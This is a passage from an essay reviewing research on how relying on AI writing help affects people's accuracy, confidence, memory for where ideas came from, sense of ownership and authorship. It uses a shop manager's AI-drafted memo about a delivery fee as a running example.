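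People with access to ChatGPT were also more confident (77%) than those working alone (65%). Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the rest.

In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. The same participants got both the payment and the feedback, so we can't tell which one mattered.

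Payment and feedback also raised accuracy by about 22 points when people had no AI, so they seem to have made people think harder in general. They did not clearly reduce the harm from a wrong AI answer. Compared with having no AI, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 19 points with payment and feedback and by 12 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The manager has a strong incentive to get the memo right but gets no feedback, because nobody will say which of the three causes is correct.

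Having an answer available also makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI, but only 6% of the time when they could consult it. In another, AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. Rewarding correct answers and fining people for wrong ones helped only a little. In a version that reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%.

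### When accepting an answer is reasonable

Both teams made their AI wrong far more often than people would normally expect, and did not warn participants. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on such bad advice can't be sensible delegation, but whether it is sensible depends on what a person can know about the source at the time. Someone who has no idea what colour the turtle is has good reason to use an answer from a source that is usually right. Shaw and Nave accept this point, and write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the system is better than the person.

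Their own figures show how low the bar can be. If r is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, the Study 1 results give:

accuracy with AI available = 71.0 × r + 31.5 × (1 − r)

This equals the 45.8% that people scored alone when r is about 0.36, so an AI that was right only half the time would still have helped on average. The break-even point was about 0.53 for the people in Study 3 who received payment and feedback, who did better on the puzzles without AI. These figures assume that people would follow an AI as often as they followed this one, however reliable it was.

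The manager may therefore have good reason to believe the memo if the model is usually right about such things. But that doesn't enable the manager to explain the memo's conclusion, and the colleague is asking for explanations.

### Judging one's own score

People who rely on AI may misjudge how well they are doing. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each question, and it could supply the whole answer. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* presents overestimates like this as an effect of using AI.

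Unlike the first study, the second included a group without AI. The researchers also promised both groups extra money for accurate estimates. People with AI scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated by nearly four questions, so AI improved scores without making estimates less accurate. In the first study, Fernandes and colleagues found more overestimation with AI, but they compared their participants with people from an earlier study by another team.

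The researchers also asked the AI users in the first study how many questions they would have solved alone. The average answer was 11.6, about five fewer than they thought they had solved with AI and about two more than people without AI solved in the second study. People who had actually worked alone overestimated their scores by more than that. The comparison is rough because the AI users were guessing how they would have done, while a different group was estimating how they had done. Still, it suggests that AI users don't simply mistake the AI's ability for their own.

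AI users had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person are compared, the person would have been more confident in the correct one about 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. Fernandes and colleagues consider this very low, but the first study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether AI was the cause. People who said they had more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

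### Illusions of understanding in science

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI can also leave scientists believing that they understand more about the world than they do. AI appeals to scientists as a way to overcome human limitations and make research more productive and objective, but it can create this false belief by exploiting those same limitations.

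Messeri and Crockett describe three such illusions. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions scientists urge not to trust artificial intelligence* explains that in the illusion of explanatory depth, people treat the AI's knowledge as their own. In the illusion of breadth, scientists drift towards questions that AI can help answer and overlook the others. For example, if they use AI in place of human participants, they may neglect behaviour that it can't imitate. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe an AI system has no point of view.

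The illusion of breadth could easily affect the manager. The memo looks thorough because it gives three causes, but all three concern the fee because that is all the manager mentioned. It leaves out another possible cause, which is that deliveries have been slower since spring.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists generally suffer from illusions of understanding. Heck points out that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and that scientists who treat them as provisional know this. Methods such as formal modelling and preregistration (publishing the plan for a study before running it) also help expose what scientists have not understood.

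People who know that an explanation is incomplete are not under an illusion of understanding. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) limits the term to people who believe that an explanation is correct and that they have understood the topic, when at least one of those beliefs is false. Messeri and Crockett give reasons to expect more of these false beliefs as scientists use AI, but their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how common such beliefs are.

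### Testing the delivery-fee argument

Fernandes, quoted by Aalto University, suggests that AI systems could ask users to explain their reasoning, so that they have to "face their illusion of knowledge". The manager can do the same by adapting Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. The manager rates their understanding of the memo from one to seven, writes out step by step how the fee leads to fewer repeat orders, and then rates their understanding again. The memo can stay open, because the exercise tests understanding rather than memory.

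For the memo's first cause, the manager might write:

1. The fee appears only at the last step of the checkout.
2. Customers who expected to pay £4 less are annoyed and leave.
3. Repeat orders fall.

A step is missing between the second and third. Customers placing a repeat order have probably paid the fee before, so it shouldn't surprise them. Surprise could explain why the shop loses new customers, but the manager was trying to explain a fall in repeat orders.

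The manager might fill the gap by supposing that customers pay the fee once, resent it and never come back. The memo recommends measuring how many shoppers leave at each step of the checkout, but that wouldn't test this explanation, because customers who never return to the shop won't appear in those figures. It would be more useful to compare how often people reorder after paying for delivery and after getting it free.

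Even then, the manager would have to explain why repeat orders fell when they did. If the fee has been £4 for years, something else must have changed. Rival shops may have started offering free delivery, which would fit the memo's second cause, or the slower deliveries may have caused the fall.

The test works only if the manager writes out the causal steps, since a summary of the memo would leave out the same step. Even then, the manager could write down a bad step without noticing. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to answer a question about the mechanism as well as explain it. A colleague could ask the manager a similar question before Thursday, such as why a fee that customers already know about would surprise them.

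## Remembering which ideas were one's own

If the manager repairs the argument before Thursday, the memo will combine the manager's hunch, the model's three causes and a new step: customers pay the fee once, resent it and never come back. A month later, a colleague may ask where that explanation came from. To answer, the manager will need source memory, which is memory for where an idea or text came from. People can remember an idea perfectly and still misremember who had it.

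### How people work out where an idea came from

Johnson and Mitchell set out the leading theory, the source monitoring framework, in *Source Monitoring*. Memories usually aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from what the memories contain. Memories of things people saw or heard tend to include more sights, sounds and places, while memories of things they imagined tend to include more of their own thinking. Someone who remembers struggling towards an answer will probably conclude that the answer was theirs.

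People mostly make these judgements quickly, without deliberation, but they can also check them. For example, someone may vividly remember Frank talking at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that night. People are more likely to check when a mistake would have serious consequences. Mistakes are more common when two sources are similar, or when people's attention was divided at the time.

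Remembered effort is a useful clue to whether an idea was one's own. People judge more accurately whether they produced a word themselves when producing it was hard, for example when they had to name an uncommon member of a category. But effort during the memory test itself can mislead them. In *Effects of repetition of mental operations on memory for occurrence and origin* (Rabinowitz, 1990), participants read some words and completed others from fragments, such as "ST-DE-T" after the word "school". In the memory test, they again read some words and completed others, and said which they had completed the first time. Completing a word in the test made them more likely to say they had completed it originally, even if they had only read it, and made their judgements less accurate overall. Rabinowitz had expected that filling in the letters again would remind people of having done it before.

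The manager could make the same mistake. Writing out how the fee leads to fewer repeat orders is a good way to find gaps in the memo, but it also leaves the manager with a memory of having worked out causes that the model supplied. The manager's own hunch may have taken almost no effort, so there is less remembered work to suggest that it was theirs.

### Claiming a partner's ideas

Psychologists have studied these mistakes since the 1980s under the name "unconscious plagiarism" or "cryptomnesia". In the usual experiment, people take turns with others coming up with answers, and later try to list only their own. Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, had people solve a puzzle task with a partner. Participants claimed more of their partner's solutions as their own when the two people's solutions were harder to tell apart.

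People can also mistake a computer's ideas for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people alternated with a "computer partner" in finding words in letter puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found themselves. They plagiarised substantially more than people in an earlier experiment who took turns naming members of categories. A language model's ideas should be even harder to tell apart from one's own, because the model builds its reply around what the user has just typed.

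People are especially likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they have worked on it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, asked participants to think of ways to improve some of a group's ideas and to imagine others. A week later, participants claimed more of the other members' ideas as their own if they had improved those ideas, but not if they had only imagined them. Offering money for avoiding plagiarism did not change this pattern.

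Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, repeated the experiment to find out why. Students in groups of four suggested unusual uses for objects such as a brick, or ways to improve student life. They then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, to suit either themselves or someone over 65. A week later, they tried to list their own ideas. The table shows how much of each student's list had come from somebody else.

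| What the student did with the idea | Uses for objects | Student life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined it | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved it for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved it for an older person | 36.2% | 41.1% |

Improving ideas for an older person had the same effect as improving them for oneself, which suggests that students did not claim ideas because they had adapted them to their own tastes. Nor were improved ideas just easier to remember, since imagining an idea helped students recall their own ideas as much as improving it did. Perfect and Stark conclude that improving an idea feels like having one, so people later mistake the memory of improving it for a memory of thinking of it.

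They also describe an earlier experiment in which people imagined ideas that somebody else had improved. People claimed no more of these ideas as their own than usual, so the extra detail was not enough to make them do so. By the same reasoning, the manager's risk of claiming the model's causes comes from developing them, and is small if the manager only reads them.

These percentages represent only a few ideas per student. Each student could have claimed 24 ideas from the other three members, 12 that the student had improved for their own use and 12 that they had left alone. In the experiment with objects, students claimed an average of 1.4 of the ideas they had improved and 0.3 of those they had left alone. They had presumably forgotten some of the ideas they didn't claim.

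People also misremember their own ideas as someone else's. In one experiment in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016), pairs of people took turns naming things such as fruits and sports. A week later, they wrote what they remembered in two columns, one for their own answers and one for their partner's. They put 17% of their own answers in the partner's column and 22% of the partner's answers in their own, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper also cites a study in which people gave away their own ideas more often than they claimed other people's, except when they had improved the ideas, in which case claiming was more common.

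### Ideas and sentences made with a chatbot

For *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues gave 184 adults eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans or divide the work on a group essay fairly. Participants came up with five ideas for each problem, each a few keywords long, and then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. They produced half of the ideas and half of the sentences with a chatbot, and the rest alone.

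One participant thought of "each writes a paragraph" alone, then completed the idea by using AI for a sentence about how this would share the work equally. Another did the reverse, taking "Resilient Infrastructure" from the AI and writing a sentence about buildings and roads that can survive floods and storms. When the AI supplied both the idea and the sentence, the participant had delegated the work, although the researchers had still chosen the problem.

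About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones, without the keywords. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the session would test their memory. Participants said whether they remembered working on each solution. If they did, they also said whether they had AI support in coming up with the idea, and whether they had it in writing the sentence.

| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
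|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Person | AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Person | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| AI | AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the raw averages were lower. Across all four kinds of solution, participants recognised 86.9% of their own solutions and correctly identified the source of 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences. The 97.6% in the top row is probably a misprint for about 98.3%, which fits the paper's odds ratios and margin of error.

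People were less likely to recognise a solution when AI had written the sentence describing it, as the generation effect would predict. Who wrote the sentence mattered more than who had the idea, but this may be because the test showed people only the sentences.

Participants also wrongly recognised solutions they had never seen: 18% of those to unfamiliar problems and 39% of those to problems they had worked on. Each unseen solution to a familiar problem contained a proper name meant to make it stand out; one proposed "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp".

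### Losing credit and taking it

Letting AI write a sentence about their own idea made people much more likely to wrongly say that AI had helped with the idea itself. They made this mistake 36% of the time, compared with about 8% when they wrote the sentence themselves.

Participants made the opposite error even more often. When AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, participants said 62% of the time that they had come up with the idea alone. Random guessing would have been more accurate, so something must have biased them toward the wrong answer. Perfect and Stark's account suggests that writing a sentence about an idea takes some of the same thinking as coming up with one, and that a week later people may be unable to tell the two apart.

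Some of the answers scored as wrong may be fair. A person who turns "Resilient Infrastructure" into a sentence about roads and buildings that survive floods has supplied much of the proposal, and might reasonably say "I did" when asked who came up with the sentence's "underlying idea". Participants could also have typed their own suggestion into the chatbot and pasted its version, which the researchers would have counted as an idea produced with AI. So 62% probably overestimates how often people claimed ideas they had contributed nothing to.

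The manager could make both errors. The manager's hunch, written up in the model's memo, is like a person's idea in an AI's sentence, so the manager may come to think that the model spotted the problem with the fee. The model's suggested causes, once the manager reworks them, are like AI ideas in a person's own sentences, so the manager may come to think of those causes as their own. In the University of Bayreuth press release *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka describes the same two risks, that people may adopt AI's ideas as their own or underestimate their own abilities.

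Misremembering where a claim came from can also distort how much the manager trusts it. The memo includes the claim that customers have come to expect free delivery from rival shops, which the model inferred without seeing any of the shop's customers. If the manager later remembers this as their own idea, they may assume it came from talking to customers and treat it as evidence for the hunch, even though the model guessed it to support that hunch.

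### Separating memory from guessing

Someone who has forgotten where an idea came from can still guess correctly, so the scores in the table mix memory with luck. The researchers tried to separate them with a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that breaks each answer into steps. A person either recognises the solution or doesn't. If they recognise it, they either remember its source or have to guess. If s is the chance of remembering the source and g is the chance of guessing "with AI", then for solutions that people recognise:

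correct about own idea = s + (1 − s) × (1 − g)

correct about AI idea = s + (1 − s) × g

| | Ideas | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the solution | 86% | 86% |
| Remembered the source, if recognised (s) | 39% | 62% |
| Guessed "with AI", if source forgotten (g) | 43% | 60% |

People remembered the source of only about two in five of the ideas they recognised. When they had to guess, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to AI. The researchers suggest this is because ideas feel like one's own thoughts, while fluent sentences seem like something a chatbot would write.

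In the model, "remembered" covers anything that leads people to the right answer more often than guessing would, including clues in the text, so not all of it is necessarily memory. More than half of the participants said that tone, grammar or British and American spelling sometimes helped them decide. The researchers argue against this explanation by noting that people in other studies could identify AI-written text only 50% to 55% of the time, far below the 79% to 92% here. But those people were judging strangers' writing, and it should be easier to notice that a sentence doesn't sound like one's own.

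The model also uses the same values of s and g for all ideas, whoever wrote the sentence. With the values above, it predicts that people will be right about 74% of their own ideas and 65% of AI's ideas. Their actual accuracy ranged from 64% to 92% for their own ideas and from 38% to 79% for AI's, depending on who wrote the sentence.

A simple explanation is that people who have forgotten where an idea came from assume it had the same source as the sentence in front of them. If they remembered the source of 39% of ideas in every condition, then to produce the scores in the first table they would have to guess "on my own" for 88% to 100% of the rest when they had written the sentence, but for only 34% to 41% when AI had written it. This calculation is rough, and AI may also have weakened people's memory. We can't tell from the researchers' model whether it did, because the model doesn't estimate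 memory separately for each combination of person and AI.

If people infer an idea's source from the sentence, they score well on solutions that came entirely from AI (79.3%) because the inference happens to be right. Someone who had delegated everything could get a perfect score by answering "with AI" every time, without remembering anything. The 79.3% therefore may not support the researchers' conclusion that sticking to one way of working, either all human or all AI, helps people remember sources.

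### How sure people were

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When asked where an idea had come from, their confidence averaged 85 if they had done everything alone and 79 to 80 if AI had been involved. They seem to have sensed that AI made the question harder, but not how much harder. When the idea was the AI's and the sentences were their own, they were right about the idea's source 38% of the time, but their confidence averaged 80.

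Their confidence also did little to help them find their mistakes. When they had worked alone, they were about 11 points more confident in right answers about an idea than in wrong ones. When they had shared the work with AI, the difference was less than two points whichever way the work was divided, and could have been chance. So when a manager has shared the work with AI, feeling certain that a cause was their own idea is weak evidence that it was. Confidence was a better guide for judgements about sentences, where people were 6 to 11 points more confident when they were right.

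At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. They overestimated their scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Part of this modest overconfidence may come from the scoring. Participants judged how well they had matched ideas and sentences to their sources, while the researchers also counted whether they had recognised old solutions and rejected new ones.

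### Pasted text and three-word ideas

When participants used AI, they had to paste the chatbot's text into the answer box and could change it only by deleting parts. When they worked alone, they had to type. This kept the two sources separate, but people at work often retype, trim and rewrite what a model gives them. Landau and Marsh's results suggest that this would make the two sources harder to tell apart. But pasting takes so little thought that it may have made the AI's contributions unusually easy to forget.

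The ideas were also much smaller than the manager's. The typical idea was three words long and the typical sentence was 26 words, so the AI had little reasoning to supply. Participants produced 40 ideas in one sitting, on problems the researchers had set, and switched repeatedly between working alone and using AI. The manager had one hunch, about a shop they know well, which should be easier to keep track of. Several participants said sources were easier to identify on topics they already knew.

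The manager can also look up the original conversation, which participants could not. The single line the manager typed is good evidence that the suspicion about the fee came first. It is less helpful for anything the manager and the model worked out over several exchanges, or for reasons the manager had in mind but never typed. Zindulka recommends recording from the outset how a text came about instead of trying to remember it afterwards.

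The experiment did not test understanding, because nobody asked participants to explain their solutions or say when those solutions would fail. A wrong answer about an idea's source is therefore not evidence of a poor grasp of the idea. People made the most false claims about the source of AI ideas that they had put into words themselves, and they may well have understood those ideas better than the ones they correctly remembered leaving to the chatbot.

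## Feeling that a text is one's own and answering for it

The manager could remember exactly which parts of the memo the model wrote and still feel that all of it, or none of it, is theirs. Neither the memory nor the feeling determines who has to answer for the memo on Thursday.

### Where the feeling comes from

Psychologists call the feeling that something is one's own "psychological ownership". According to the main theory, which the organisational researchers Pierce, Kostova and Dirks published in 2001, people develop this feeling by controlling a thing, getting to know it intimately and investing themselves in it.

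Completion removes most of the manager's investment in the memo, because they typed one line and the model wrote the rest. It also removes the intimate knowledge that comes from working out an argument, though the manager can regain some by studying the memo and repairing its gaps. The manager keeps a good deal of control, since they chose the subject and can delete a cause, ask for another version or throw the memo away. But until they understand the argument, they can do little more than accept or reject the model's text.

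People's own definitions of ownership overlap with the theory. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, participants mostly said a text was theirs if it reflected their ideas, if they had written it or if they were proud of it.

### How much the person supplies

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) varied how much people contributed to short stories. They asked 31 people for stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three assigned nouns, such as "boy, boat, cat". Participants wrote one story alone and had GPT-3.5 write the others from prompts of different lengths. The shortest prompts only repeated the three nouns, so the model came up with the whole story. Nearly all the longer prompts included some of the plot, which the model then completed.

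In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) had 131 people write short argumentative essays on set questions. Participants could press a key to see GPT-3's suggestions for the next sentence in one condition and for the next paragraph in another. The model continued from what they had written so far, and they could edit or ignore its suggestions.

Both teams asked people how much ownership they felt but didn't test what they understood or remembered. The table shows how far ownership fell compared with writing alone. The experiments used different scales, so the table gives each fall as a percentage of the scale's full range.

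| Experiment | What the model worked from | What the model wrote | Fall in ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and Vogel | Three assigned nouns | The whole story | 75% |
| | 50–100 words from the person | The whole story | 40% |
| | 150–200 words from the person | The whole story | 29% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | The person's essay so far | The next sentence, on request | 19% |
| | The person's essay so far | The next paragraph, on request | 30% |

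People felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts, but only up to a point. In a second experiment with 34 people, Joshi and Vogel asked for prompts even longer than the story. Ownership ratings stayed at about 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for stories people wrote alone. So someone who writes a full draft and has a model rewrite it may still feel that the result is less theirs.

The quality of the help doesn't explain the loss of ownership. In Dhillon and colleagues' experiment, writers felt less ownership both with paragraph suggestions, which slightly improved the essays, and with sentence suggestions, which made them slightly worse.

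### From personal notes to finished goals

Newer models are better at tailoring text to the user, which might reduce the loss of ownership. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested this with GPT-5.2 and 470 American adults, who each wrote at least 100 words about their past year. Half then wrote three personal goals based on what they had written. For the other half, GPT-5.2 wrote the goals based on what the participants had written, and they retyped the goals word for word.

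| | Wrote their own goals | Model wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| How well formed the goals were (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Said they had acted on at least two goals after two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

An AI judge rated the model's goals as better formed, and human raters who checked a sample also preferred them. But people felt less ownership of the model's goals, by 34% of the scale, a drop similar to those with older models. Two weeks later, they also remembered the model's goals less accurately, even though those goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember them by.

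Chi and colleagues conclude that people were less motivated because they felt less ownership. That is plausible, but the researchers varied who wrote the goals rather than how much ownership people felt. The low scores for "what I truly want" suggest that the model often picked the wrong goals, which could also explain the lower motivation. The researchers had excluded anyone who had already made New Year's resolutions, and the reflection was about the past, so the model had to choose the goals as well as word them. The manager, by contrast, had at least chosen the claim about the fee. A closer test of completing half-formed ideas would let people name each goal in a few words and have the model work out the rest.

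### Effort that adds nothing

People can also feel more ownership without contributing more. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) made short prompts tedious to send. Anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down a button for up to a minute in one version, or drag a slider up and down as many as 225 times in another. Among the 29 participants, median prompt length rose from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. Median ownership of the resulting stories rose from 28 out of 100 to 41 and 47.5, respectively. Practice may explain part of the rise, because everyone used the ordinary version first.

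Ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding people found the task than to how much they wrote. Dragging a slider adds nothing to a story, but one participant said it created "a slightly deeper connection" to the story because it felt like work.

Low felt ownership, on the other hand, can be accurate. People who typed three assigned nouns rated their ownership at 1.8 out of 7, and they had contributed almost nothing. The essay writers who used ChatGPT and claimed little ownership may have been right too. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that few studies compare people's sense of authorship with what they contributed, so we don't know how often such feelings are accurate.

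If the manager feels that the memo isn't really theirs, that is useful information. A tool could remove the feeling by making them work harder to send the request, but they would be no better able to explain why a late fee puts customers off.

### Signing what the model wrote

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, found that people often put their names to text they don't feel they own. Thirty people posted postcards from an imaginary trip to New York on a website. Each person wrote one postcard, and GPT-3 wrote three more. Participants could edit one of the three slightly and choose another from three versions, but they could only accept the last. They tended to say that the AI's postcards belonged to the AI, yet only six or seven of the 30 credited it as an author on each one.

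This was partly because of the form they filled in. The first study had an empty box for the author's name. In a second study, 96 people chose from a list that included the AI, and 74% credited it. When the researchers said that a person called Sasha had written the text, 82% credited a human ghostwriter. People felt slightly more ownership when they thought the ghostwriter was an AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. (Chi and colleagues seem to have mistaken this figure for the overall effect of AI help on ownership.)

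Something similar may be happening in academic publishing. Mirończuk cites an analysis by He and Bu (2026) in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI use, but only about 0.1% of the papers examined since 2023 disclosed using it. Statistical signs in the papers' text suggested that far more authors had used AI. Some may have used it only to polish their English, which not every policy requires authors to disclose.

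Signing such a text isn't necessarily dishonest, because a manager who signs the memo may only mean "I stand behind this". Readers may take the signature to mean "I wrote this", though, so it would be clearer to say how the memo came about.

A manager who doesn't feel that the memo is theirs is still accountable for it, but may not act that way. Joshi and Vogel measured ownership by averaging answers to four questions, one of which asked how responsible people felt for the story. Answers to the four were very closely related, so people who felt little ownership generally felt little responsibility too. Nobody was going to question them about a short story, but if the same happens at work, the manager may prepare less for a meeting where they will have to answer for every claim.

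### Whether it is still the same idea

The memo opens with the manager's claim that the delivery fee is driving customers away, but it may have changed the idea behind that claim. Suppose the complaint the manager overheard came from a customer who had paid £4 for a parcel that arrived a week late. Then the manager's half-formed idea was that customers resent paying for poor service, and the obvious remedy is faster delivery. The model had no information about the late parcel. It argued that the fee itself is the problem and recommended free delivery above £30.

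The manager may not notice, because they typed the opening sentence. They could check by writing down what prompted the hunch before reading the memo, then looking for it in the argument. They could also ask what would change their mind. If deliveries became faster and repeat orders recovered while the fee stayed at £4, that would suggest the manager's idea was right, not the memo's.

Colleagues are unlikely to spot the substitution for them. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite real posts, then showed originals and rewrites to 214 people. Readers could tell whether AI had altered a post only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. One prompt told the model to add a new idea and make the post more engaging. Readers found those versions more trustworthy, but the added idea may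 not be the reason. The people who wrote the original posts took no part, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted the additions as their own.

### When the text changes the writer's mind

The manager might read the model's argument, agree with it and adopt it. But writing with a model can itself change what people believe.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

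Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same with autocomplete, which offers to finish a sentence as the person types. In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with biased suggestions. The people who received biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position and were generally unaware of the change. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect, which surprised the researchers because such warnings can protect people against misinformation.

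In both projects, the researchers chose the topic, and each participant wrote the text with the model. The final surveys measured participants' opinions but not whether they could defend them. People also change their minds when they read a good argument, so a changed opinion isn't necessarily a worse one. But people who don't notice that their opinion has changed have no reason to ask whether the argument justified the change.

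The researchers gave these assistants a bias, whereas the manager's model wrote arguments for the manager's own suspicion. The more likely risk for the manager is becoming more certain about the fee than the evidence justifies, but this is a guess, since neither project tested a model that supports the user's own position.

### What an author has to be able to do

If people can sincerely hold an opinion that AI gave them, sincerely approving a text may not be enough to make them its author. Philosophers and journal editors disagree about what else authorship requires.

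According to Mirończuk, the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes "distant writing", in which a person sets the requirements for a literary work, selects from what the model writes and remains accountable for the result. This makes sense for a novel, because readers judge the story on the page and don't need the novelist to prove anything.

For scientific claims, Mirończuk considers design and approval not enough without authorial warrant. A practical test of warrant is whether the author can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim. Many medical journals also require more than approval. Under their criteria, as summarised by Draxler and colleagues, authors must contribute to the conception of the work or its analysis, write or critically revise the text, approve the final version and take responsibility for it. The manager's hunch might count as a contribution to the conception, but the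 manager would still have to revise the memo critically.

The objection to requiring a defence is that human authors often can't provide one. A statistician and a biologist may write a paper together that neither could defend in full. The philosopher Neil Levy uses such cases to argue that we can't exclude AI from authorship just because it can't answer for a whole paper. Mirończuk responds that each author should have to defend only the claims in their own contribution.

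That works for the statistician and the biologist because together they can answer for everything. It works less well for a person and a model. The model can produce an explanation on request, but it can't bear responsibility if the explanation is wrong, so nobody answers for a claim the manager can't defend.

The two views also lead to different conclusions about Druckenmiller's op-ed. If directing and approving the text are enough, Druckenmiller is its author as long as the AI followed the directions. If an author must be able to defend the reasoning, someone would have to question Druckenmiller about the argument to determine whether Druckenmiller is the author.

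The stricter view is more convincing for the manager's memo because colleagues will rely on the memo's reasons when deciding whether to give up income from the fee. The manager can meet that stricter standard by defending the causes they have checked against the shop's own orders, and either cutting the claim about rival shops or presenting it as the model's guess.

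## How the timing and form of help change the result

To defend the memo's causes, the manager has to understand them. A beginner can spend a whole evening on a problem and learn very little, while someone who studies a good solution at least sees how it works. So the manager may not have needed to work out the causes alone, though the experiments on lost practice might suggest otherwise.

### Learning from a finished solution

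Beginners often learn more from studying a solved problem than from trying to solve it themselves. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect. John Sweller and Graham Cooper reported it for school algebra in 1985. Some of their students alternated between studying a solved equation and solving a similar one, while others solved every equation themselves. The students who saw solutions finished the practice much sooner, and afterwards they solved similar equations faster and with fewer errors. Sweller argues that beginners use most of their attention searching for a method and have little left for noticing why it works.

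The advantage held only for equations with the same structure as the practice equations. If arguments work the same way, studying the memo could help the manager explain why a delivery fee loses customers, but not what a charge for returns would do.

The advantage also shrinks as people learn more, and can even become a disadvantage, a pattern known as the expertise reversal effect. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes studies in which readers who knew little about a subject understood more from a text with fuller explanations, while those with enough prior knowledge understood more from a text with less explanation. According to *Rethinking pre-training*, this usually happens because experts find detailed guidance redundant or distracting.

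The manager knows the shop well but may never have written an argument about pricing, so it's unclear whether they count as an expert. The reversal may not apply here anyway. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* points out that the reversal appears in subjects with fixed rules, such as algebra, while in legal and clinical reasoning both beginners and advanced learners seem to benefit from examples. Explaining a fall in sales is more like diagnosing a patient than solving an equation, so a finished argument might help even an experienced manager.

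How much people learn from an explanation also depends on what they do with it. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked 14 pupils to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation to themselves, while 10 others read the text twice. The explainers' test scores rose by 32 percentage points and the readers' by 22, though explaining took longer. Researchers call explaining material to oneself self-explanation, and *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* treats it as a possible reason worked examples help.

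Self-explanation can also waste time. In *Benefit or Bottleneck?*, people learning to program in Python completed exercises and received personalised feedback from an AI. One group was also prompted to explain the feedback to themselves. The prompts doubled the time people spent on feedback, cut the number of exercises they completed by 40% and never improved their performance. The AI's feedback may already have provided the explanations that the prompts asked for. A manager with a single memo to write would lose less, because there are no further exercises to miss.

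### Better letters with less effort

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people can also learn from AI's finished work. Participants learned five principles of clear writing, then practised on a badly written cover letter. Some used an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter using the same principles, and they could edit the result. Everyone later rewrote a different letter without AI. The researchers supplied the original letters and the AI supplied the new wording, so this was closer to delegation than to completing someone's idea.

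In the first of three experiments, with 2,238 people, those who practised with AI pressed about a quarter as many keys as those who practised alone, but wrote better letters on a later unaided test. The table gives the differences on that test in standard deviations.

| Practice | Compared with | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | No practice | 0.47 |
| With AI | Practice alone | 0.38 |
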